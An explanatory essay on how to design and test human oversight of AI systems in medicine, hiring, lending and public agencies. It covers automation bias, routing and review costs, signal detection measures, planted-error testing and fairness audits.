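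Some of the comparisons were unfair to the doctors. In a test of a Microsoft system, they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The essay also cites a trial that is good evidence for automating one narrow, measurable task. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care.

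Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. This is a reason to check their choice of studies, but it does not affect the arithmetic. The authors make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

Doctors' organisations reject the conclusion. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that "physicians have to be in the loop". He asked whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many would not, but their preference does not show which treatment is more likely to save them.

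### Rare errors and unrealistic tests

One objection is that average accuracy treats all errors alike. A reviewer who adds ten unnecessary follow-up tests and prevents one death has increased the number of errors, but most people would want to keep that reviewer. In the table above, when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer lowers average accuracy if the false-override rate exceeds 0.5%. If each missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false override, that rate can reach about 10% before the reviewer does more harm than good.

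Whether reviewers catch the severe errors has to be tested. They may easily notice a dose ten times too high and still overlook a missing diagnosis. The comparison also needs to include the worst mistakes people make on their own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI support reduced the number of very low scores, so removing the AI could cause severe errors too. A short test, such as the first 250 renewals in Utah's pilot, may contain no example of a rare error, whether a person or the AI makes it.

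Deciding how much worse one kind of error is than another is a moral judgement. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of nearly 116,000 screening cases, AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54. The AI would also have called back 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the human reader. For every 1,000 women, that is about two more cancers found and ten more women called back. People have to decide whether finding the extra cancers justifies calling back the extra women.

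Another empirical objection is that a test may not show how well an AI, or the people it competes with, will perform in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a screening programme, half of which showed cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, without AI, they caught 81% but cleared only 67%, probably because they expected more cancers in a test and became quicker to suspect one. An AI could therefore find fewer cancers than radiologists in such a test but more in ordinary screening, or raise fewer false alarms in the test but lose that advantage in ordinary screening.

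Real use can also expose failures that developers did not report. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial sepsis alert, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff who saw the alerts one patient at a time had not noticed this. Having a person review an AI's output therefore does little to make up for poor testing. A hospital would learn more by running the AI on its own patients and counting the errors.

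Better scores on a task may also fail to make patients healthier. Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that AI in the Kenyan trial improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before AI replaces clinicians. If an AI working alone did better in such trials, this objection would no longer apply to the tasks and patients tested.

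### Who answers, and who decides what is right

Even a perfectly run trial would not settle the objection that someone must answer to the person affected. This is mainly a moral claim, and one version of it is that an injured patient should be able to get an explanation and compensation. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has already received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. But a hospital or a developer can accept liability without a doctor approving every output, and the AMA wants developers of autonomous systems to accept it.

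The other meaning is that people are owed a decision by someone who can listen to them and be persuaded. A family that is refused a benefit may value this even if officials make more mistakes than software. Accuracy studies can't refute that view, though they can show how many more errors result from having a person decide. The view also doesn't require a person to review every case. An agency could let software approve claims and, when the software proposes a refusal, give the claimant a hearing before an official who can overrule it. Officials would then have no chance to wrongly overturn the software's correct approvals.

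The claim that an AI is "more accurate" also assumes that there is a right answer. Chess has one, since a player wins, loses or draws. Medical Economics notes that Emanuel and his co-authors use chess as a precedent, because by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. Medicine is often less clear. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI second opinions, cites research showing that when two experts disagree, it is not always possible to establish who was right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had an answer fixed in advance. Doctors graded the rest by their own judgement, so a high score partly means that they agreed with the AI.

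Some of this uncertainty is empirical, and following patients for longer may resolve it. The rest comes from differences in what people value. An AI may predict more accurately than a doctor how long a patient with advanced cancer would live with and without chemotherapy. But whether three more months are worth the side effects depends on what the patient values, so neither the AI nor the doctor can judge it more accurately than the patient.

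## How can oversight be designed so that it works?

A reviewer can stop an AI system's error only if evidence of the error reaches them, they notice it, they understand what it means and they can still act on it. At Kenwood High School, the message cancelling the gun alert reached the principal, who didn't notice it in time. Dutch officials who checked benefit applications could act on a high risk score but had no information on why it was high.

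### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues turn these requirements into a template that organisations can fill in for a particular system. One of their worked examples is a hiring tool. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which can lower the score, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English.

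A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an interview. The table applies the five conditions to this manager.

| Condition | What the hiring manager has or needs |
|---|---|
| The information is available | A warning tool reports the audio quality and the transcription error rate for each applicant |
| The reviewer notices it | The warning has to stand out among a large number of applicants |
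| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The manager has to realise that a low score may reflect a bad transcript rather than a weak answer |
| The reviewer is able to act | The manager may ignore the score and assess the applicant unaided |
| The action is feasible | The manager needs time to watch the video |

The warning tool may be harder to build than it sounds, because calculating an error rate normally requires a correct transcript for comparison, and nobody has one for a new interview. The tool would have to estimate the rate, perhaps from the transcription software's confidence scores. If the software gave high scores to words it had transcribed wrongly because of a speaker's accent, the manager would get no warning.

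A technician also monitors the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported pattern is unfair. Unlike the manager, both can stop the scoring. When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template, they found that two of the overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A written rule could prevent this, for example by requiring the manager to watch the video whenever the estimated error rate passes 10%, and the technician to suspend scoring if one group triggers that rule twice as often as another.

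Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight, which also cover the overseer's state of mind. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, which they lack if the stop button does nothing or the organisation routinely ignores their objections. They need enough knowledge to use that power and intentions that fit the role. They also need self-control, which a tired or bored person may lack.

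The hiring manager may not meet the condition on intentions, even if they aren't prejudiced. Managers are responsible for filling jobs quickly with the best candidates, and watching extra videos slows them down. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. An employer could reduce the conflict by giving the fairness check to someone whose performance rating doesn't depend on how fast the company hires.

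### Judging first, and seeing reasons

One common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that support it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters this effect, although the people asked to do so like the system less. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is sceptical of individual review but considers this one of the more promising ways to improve it.

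In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored higher when they saw the AI's opinion first, which is evidence against asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. But that AI outperformed unaided doctors, so its influence usually helped. Judging first makes more sense when the AI's errors are serious and the reviewer has a good chance of spotting them. Because reviewers must then do the whole task themselves, an organisation might require it only for a sample of cases.

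Showing reviewers the reasons for an output does not reliably help them catch errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In another experiment, giving people a clearer view of how a model worked made them worse at detecting its mistakes. This may be because an explanation gives reviewers more to read but nothing to check it against.

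The form of the explanation also matters. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in an experiment used advice from a language model. They did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed several possible diagnoses, a format that doctors know well, they were more likely to follow wrong advice.

A link to a source, such as the moment in a recording where the patient said "no chest pain", gives the reviewer something to check the note against, but it won't show what the note leaves out.

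### A traffic light for AI advice

Reviewers might also do better if they knew which outputs were suspect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. Each doctor evaluated six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

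One part of the design told doctors how accurately ChatGPT performs on a benchmark, to inform their general expectations. The other part showed them a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations.

Assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, but the true benefit could be very small. A gain of 7.6 points would be substantial, given that wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial. However, the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

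The doctors in the treatment group received both cues, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The trial also scored the doctors' reasoning rather than measuring how often they caught bad advice. A doctor might score higher by rejecting bad advice or by relying more on good advice.

The errors in the trial may also have been easier to detect with the traffic light than errors in a hospital would be. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. Real errors often come from gaps or falsehoods in training data that many models share. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green and the doctor will be more confident in a wrong answer. A hospital could measure how often this happens by running the rating models on past cases where its AI was wrong.

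### The cost of checking 3,000 outputs a day

Even a well-designed screen doesn't help if reviewers have no time to read it. Suppose an agency's AI system produces 3,000 outputs a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 100 hours. If each person can review for six hours a day, the agency needs 17 reviewers. Five reviewers could spend only 36 seconds on each output.

The table compares this with cheaper arrangements. It assumes that 60 of the 3,000 outputs (2%) are wrong, and that a reviewer catches half of the wrong outputs they see and rejects 2% of the right ones. It also assumes that the 600 outputs with the most uncertain predictions include 40 of the 60 errors.

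| What people review | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors let through | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 30 | 30 | 59 |
| A random 10% | 10 | 3 | 57 | 6 |
| The 600 most uncertain | 20 | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| The 600 most uncertain, with two reviewers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 22 |

Under these assumptions, full review rejects more correct outputs than incorrect ones. Sending only uncertain outputs to one reviewer saves 80 hours a day and catches two-thirds as many errors as full review. Adding a second reviewer for those outputs catches as many errors as full review in 40% of the time. The last result assumes that either reviewer can reject an output and that their mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches fewer additional errors.

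Routing also leaves 20 errors a day unreviewed because the system was confident about them. A random check of 5% of the other 2,400 outputs would take four hours and include about one of these errors a day. The check would protect few people directly, but over several months it could reveal a pattern. It would also test the assumption that most errors are among the uncertain outputs. If only 20 of the 60 daily errors were among them, one reviewer would catch 10 errors and let 50 through.

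Sterz and colleagues describe a more precise form of routing, in which the system produces a set of possible answers instead of one. Its designers choose how often the set must contain the right answer, say 95% of the time. The system acts on the answer if the set contains only one, and a person chooses if it contains several. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all possible answers. But with a 95% target, the set can omit the right answer in up to 5% of cases, and a person who has to choose from it cannot correct the error.

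Selective review may also be better for the reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had awarded unjustly, using what they had learned about its weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

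The participants also wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other reviewers. The study collected opinions and design ideas, so it can't show that these features would help reviewers catch more errors. But an agency that treats its 17 reviewers as a formality may struggle to keep good ones.

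### Withhold an uncertain prediction, or flag it?

When a system is uncertain, its designers can hide the prediction so that the person decides alone, or show it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls these options abstention and friction, and uses hypothetical cases in lending and criminal sentencing to compare how they could affect discrimination under UK law.

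They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives a probability *p* that a borrower will repay, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Entropy peaks at 1 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0 when the model is certain either way. A lender that sets the threshold at 0.72 would treat every prediction between about 20% and 80% as uncertain.

The same threshold can affect groups differently because models tend to be less certain about people from groups with little or poor-quality data. Suppose 10% of majority applicants and 25% of minority applicants fall in the uncertain range. If the lender withholds those predictions, minority applicants will be two and a half times as likely to wait for a manual decision and to depend on the judgement of whichever loan officer gets the file.

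Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors. But it would have to explain why it had not chosen a less harmful option, such as correcting the model's probabilities for the affected group or showing the prediction with a flag.

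Sargeant and colleagues consider flagging easier to defend, because every applicant goes through the same process and the loan officer keeps the information in the prediction. But if the model tentatively recommends a loan, the flag may encourage a prejudiced officer to refuse it. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most people's overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A small minority did improve on the algorithm, but an employer cannot easily identify them in advance.

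The argument for flagging is therefore mainly legal. Nobody has yet shown that flagging leads to fairer decisions than withholding does. Sargeant and colleagues call for studies of whether flags lead to more overrides for some groups than for others.

### Second reviewers, written reasons and training

The same AI output may mislead two reviewers even if they check a case separately, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches. An organisation could avoid this by showing the output to only one of them and sending disagreements to a third person.

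Some agencies require a second opinion only when a reviewer wants to override the system. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the safeguards that deserve testing. Such requirements may prevent careless overrides, but they also make it easier to accept an output than to reject it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may accept an output they doubt. Requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances would make the burden more even.

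Training can help people recognise errors they have seen before. Sterz and colleagues recommend exposing overseers to the system's mistakes before they work with it, and Spain's guide uses forced errors in a similar way. General training on AI is a weaker safeguard. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system, and the 20-hour course in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial did not prevent it either.

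### Who gets the blame when oversight fails

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, traces how operators with limited control took the blame for several accidents.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, but managers had known about clogged filters for weeks and had kept the plant running.

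In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people on board died. The manufacturer already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that plane. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

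When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off.

Elish acknowledges that these people made mistakes. The operators did shut off the pumps, and the pilots could have recovered from the stall. But she argues that public blame fell on the nearest person, although designers and managers had at least as much control over what happened. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while showing the technician that it had delivered none. The press blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had identified the fault.

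Sterz and colleagues set out conditions that can be used to decide how much blame is fair. They hold a person morally responsible for preventing a harm only if the person had the power to prevent it, knew enough about the situation and was in control of their own actions. A reviewer with 36 seconds per case and no access to the original documents may not meet the first two conditions, while the manager who set the caseload may meet all three.

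### Should the agency use the system at all?

Green thinks better screens and training cannot solve the main problem. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government algorithms and found that they relied on human oversight without good evidence that people could provide it. He argues that such rules give false assurance. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. For example, Detroit's police chief and the companies behind a face-recognition system had chosen to put it into use, but after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams they all blamed the investigators.

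Green's main legal example is a 2016 judgment in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. The court required judges to use their own discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the estimate. Green objects that an estimate that never changes a sentence has no purpose, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

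Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, in two stages:

1. **Written justification.** The agency explains why the algorithm suits the decision and provides evidence that people can oversee it. Researchers test this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system.
2. **Public approval.** The agency publishes its report and cannot use the algorithm until a public review approves it.

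Green would forbid some uses, including police face recognition, however well they worked. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision requires. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules, with only light supervision. An unreliable one should have no role in decisions that require a lot of discretion. In intermediate cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them.

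People who want to fix individual review reply that Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators identified a system's errors, and to growing knowledge of what helps them do so. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many mistaken risk scores. The nudge trial has since added evidence that changing the screen can improve doctors' decisions. On this view, early efforts failed because organisations designed the reviewer's job badly, so the failures don't show that the job is impossible.

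Green accepts that design can improve oversight somewhat, but says how much is an open question. He repeats Bainbridge's warning about asking people to check a machine that an organisation chose because it outperforms them. He also thinks good reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose. If officials corrected every false match, for example, a police force would find it easier to defend constant face-recognition surveillance.

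The two approaches are compatible in most cases. Green's first stage requires the kind of experiment that would show whether a traffic light or a second reviewer works, and an agency could not pass it just by appointing a reviewer. Public approval is harder to require of private employers and could delay a system that would make fewer mistakes than the current staff. An agency could also write its justification as carelessly as a reviewer signs a form, so someone independent would have to examine the evidence.

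## How can an organisation test whether its oversight works?

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers help by measuring how often they catch the AI system's errors and how often they override correct outputs, and by estimating how often the system is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is an error in the AI's output.

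### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which removes 30 errors and leaves 20. She also overrides 4% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 38 errors. That makes 58 errors, compared with 50 without review.

To generalise, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false-override rate. Per output, review removes *eH* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*)*F*. It reduces the total only if the second quantity is smaller than the first, which gives the break-even rule:

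*F* / *H* < *e* / (1 − *e*)

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is wrong, here 50 to 950, or 0.053. The reviewer's ratio is 0.04 / 0.60, or 0.067, which is too high. With the same catch rate, she would need a false-override rate below about 3.2%.

If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a false override, the right-hand side is *k* times as large. In the example, review reduces total harm once *k* exceeds about 1.3.

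The rule assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites an experiment in which an explanation helped more people recognise that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. Recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills, so a test should also check what the reviewer replaces a rejected output with.

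Many organisations may find it easiest to count overrides, but the override rate alone says little. Each of these three reviewers overrides 68 of the 1,000 outputs:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 45 | 23 | 28 |
| The reviewer in the example | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Someone choosing at random | 3 | 65 | 112 |

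A manager who saw only the override rate of 6.8% could not tell them apart. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. If overrides stop, for example, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

### Ability and threshold

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because she is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because she objects more readily. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two measures, sensitivity (*d′*) and the response threshold (*c*):

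*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The theory assumes that the reviewer feels some level of suspicion about every output. The levels for correct outputs form one bell curve, and the levels for wrong outputs form another, further up the scale. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, and is zero for someone who cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which she overrides, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive threshold means she is reluctant to override, and a negative one means she overrides readily.

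The reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.75. She is already somewhat reluctant to override, but not enough to reduce the total number of errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, she should override only if what she sees is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a right one:

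(odds that an output is right) × (harm of a false override / harm of a missed error)

In the example, the odds that an output is right are 19 to 1. The table shows how the same reviewer would perform at different thresholds if her sensitivity stayed the same.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-override rate | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her present one (0.75) | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 |
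| Best if all errors do equal harm (1.47) | 32% | 0.7% | 34 | 6 |
| Best if a missed error does 20 times the harm (−0.03) | 85% | 16% | 8 | 156 |

With the highest threshold, she catches only a third of the errors, yet the total falls to 40. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious only moves the threshold. To raise sensitivity, an organisation must give them better information, more time or more skill. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, warn that scoring only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious. Their test therefore also includes true but surprising statements, which candidates should not mark as errors.

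A tool can change how much evidence people need before they reach a conclusion without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Overall accuracy was similar with and without AI, but people who received AI recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. People who used AI to explore the evidence, without a recommendation, needed about as much evidence as those without AI. In a search for a suspect, needing less evidence would mean more false accusations. Judging sets of words is very different from police work, but the experiment shows why an organisation should count both false alarms and missed cases when it introduces a tool.

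### What to log

To calculate these rates and find out what caused the errors, an organisation needs five things for each case:

- the reviewer's first judgement, made before seeing the AI's answer
- the AI's output, with the version of the system
- the final decision
- the time the reviewer spent
- the later outcome, or an expert's verdict on the right answer

The first three show how the advice affected the reviewer when one of the two started out wrong:

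| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice made the decision worse |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice made the decision better |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejected good advice |

An organisation can compare the final decision with the reviewer's first judgement to see whether the AI helps the reviewer, and with the AI's output to see whether the reviewer improves on the AI. In both comparisons, it should count changes for the better and changes for the worse separately. The net increase of eight errors in the example combines 30 changes that corrected errors with 38 that introduced them. If most of the harmful changes involved one type of case, the organisation could stop reviewing that type and keep most of the benefit of review.

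An organisation may be able to collect reviewers' first judgements for only a random sample of cases. For the rest, it cannot tell from the log whether someone who approved a wrong output deferred to the machine or independently made the same mistake. Review time is weaker evidence. Someone who approves a ten-page file in three seconds has not read it, but if the file stays open for ten minutes, the reviewer may have been away from the screen.

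Organisations often can't observe the outcomes of particular kinds of decision. A bank learns whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To fill some of the gap, an expert can judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. The sample must include cases where the reviewer accepted the AI's output, because any errors she missed will be among them.

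### Planted errors and the airport model

When real errors are rare or hard to confirm, an organisation can plant some. Airports use an established method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was a test. It also records the share of planted threats each screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

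Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic in some way. A threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such flaws affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners who learned to look for them could score well on the test and still miss a real weapon.

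The US airport security agency, the TSA, uses planted images and sends people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, found problems with both tests. In 2015 the TSA decided that earlier pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and probably too high, and hired a contractor to run independent tests. Planted-image results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and nobody had analysed them nationally. The GAO later reported that the TSA had issued new procedures for collecting complete results. An employer could make the same mistakes if each office ran its own test and nobody compared the results.

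Planting errors in AI-written text to test reviewers has its own difficulties. When Peh and colleagues instructed a language model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use code to insert errors after the model has written its draft, choosing types that studies often find in machine-written summaries, such as unsupported additions and omissions. They also found that when the model had both the draft and the source, it corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. A reviewer could therefore pass such a test by pasting both into an AI system. If this worked as well on real errors, the organisation could automate the check and have its reviewers look for other problems.

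Testing airport screeners with an image of a gun is harmless because the gun exists only on the screen. In riskier settings, an organisation could add closed cases to the reviewer's ordinary queue and block any action on them. This would be a compromise between testing in live use and using the separate test environments in Spain's guide.

### How many errors to plant

If a reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors, the result may be precise or nearly useless, depending on how many there were.

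| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

In the example, with a false-override rate of 4%, the reviewer would have to catch 76% of errors to break even. A test with ten errors is too small to show whether she does. A test with 100 errors suggests that she does not, provided the 4% is accurate, but measuring that rate accurately takes an even larger test. If she overrides 40 of 1,000 right outputs, her true rate could be from about 2.9% to 5.4%. At 2.9%, she would need to catch only 55% of errors to break even, so the organisation still could not be sure that review adds more errors than it removes.

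A perfect score on a short test is also weak evidence. Someone who catches five errors out of five could still miss up to 45% of errors in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. The formula for sensitivity can't be used at 100%, because z becomes infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues adopt, makes the calculation possible but adds no information. It adds half to the number caught and one to the number planted, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

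A reviewer who sees one planted error a day needs 100 working days to see 100. Ten reviewers together need ten days, but their combined result is a team average and could hide one person who approves everything.

### Planting errors changes how people review

Planting many errors in a short time would give a faster answer, but people search differently when targets are common. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which at most 30% did. When targets were rarer, people became much more reluctant to report one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell images with a target from images without one did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may overstate the effect.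 In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%. A test in which half the outputs are wrong could therefore make reviewers look far better than they are in daily work.

Planted targets can also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a planted T, followed by feedback, made students more likely to find the Ts in ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. By the same logic, planting invented drug names in clinical notes might do little to help doctors notice omissions.

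The improvement seems to occur because planted targets make real ones appear more common, so it might fade if the planting stopped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier study, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. Under the break-even rule, the extra false alarms could cancel the gain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

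Organisations also need to be careful about how they give reviewers feedback. Walter cites an experiment in which feedback on past decisions improved people's performance and helped them recognise a biased algorithm. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Where errors are rare, periodic summaries might work better, although there is too little research on them to know.

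### Testing for gaps between groups

A reviewer may be accurate on average and still serve one group badly. The organisation therefore has to calculate catch rates and false-override rates for each group, and the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. It should also compare the AI's proposals with the final decisions. If an AI system shortlists 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the women's shortlisting rate is 75% of the men's. If recruiters change this to 270 women and 410 men, the ratio falls to 66%, so their review has widened the gap.

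Small numbers, such as the seven people on the shortlist that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, cannot support such conclusions. An employer would need about 350 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 30% and 40%. Frequent testing, on the other hand, produces false alarms. An organisation that makes 20 comparisons every month at the usual 5% significance level can expect about one false alarm a month even if no gaps exist. It can recheck an alarm on new data before changing the system, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

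The organisation also has to decide what counts as unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker consider this necessary before anyone can measure how well people detect unfairness. If 100 of 1,000 benefit claims from one group contain errors, and 50 of 1,000 from another, a flawless system would flag the first group twice as often. It would be unfair if fairness means equal flag rates, but fair if it means equal error rates, because both groups' error rates would be zero. An agency that chose its standard after seeing the results could pick whichever made the system look fair.

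### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular system, group of reviewers and mix of cases, and even small changes to these can alter it. In one of Peh and colleagues' test tasks, a language model left a particular fault in its work nine times out of ten. After they added six facts irrelevant to what the person had to do, the model left the fault four times out of ten. An organisation that relies on last year's error rate may therefore use the wrong break-even point.

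It makes sense to repeat the full test after a major update or a change in staff or workload, and to check a small random sample all year. Someone has to remain responsible after launch for these checks to happen, but none of the 12 clinical AI studies in the review described earlier reported that anyone did. The organisation should also decide beforehand what result will lead it to retrain reviewers, narrow the system's use or suspend it, because managers can otherwise explain away a bad result.

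### Should the law require a test before use?

In 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, Walter proposed testing the human oversight of every high-risk system as part of its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. The simplest test would compare results under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. An article in The Parliament Magazine also called for randomised controlled trials. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but not such a trial.

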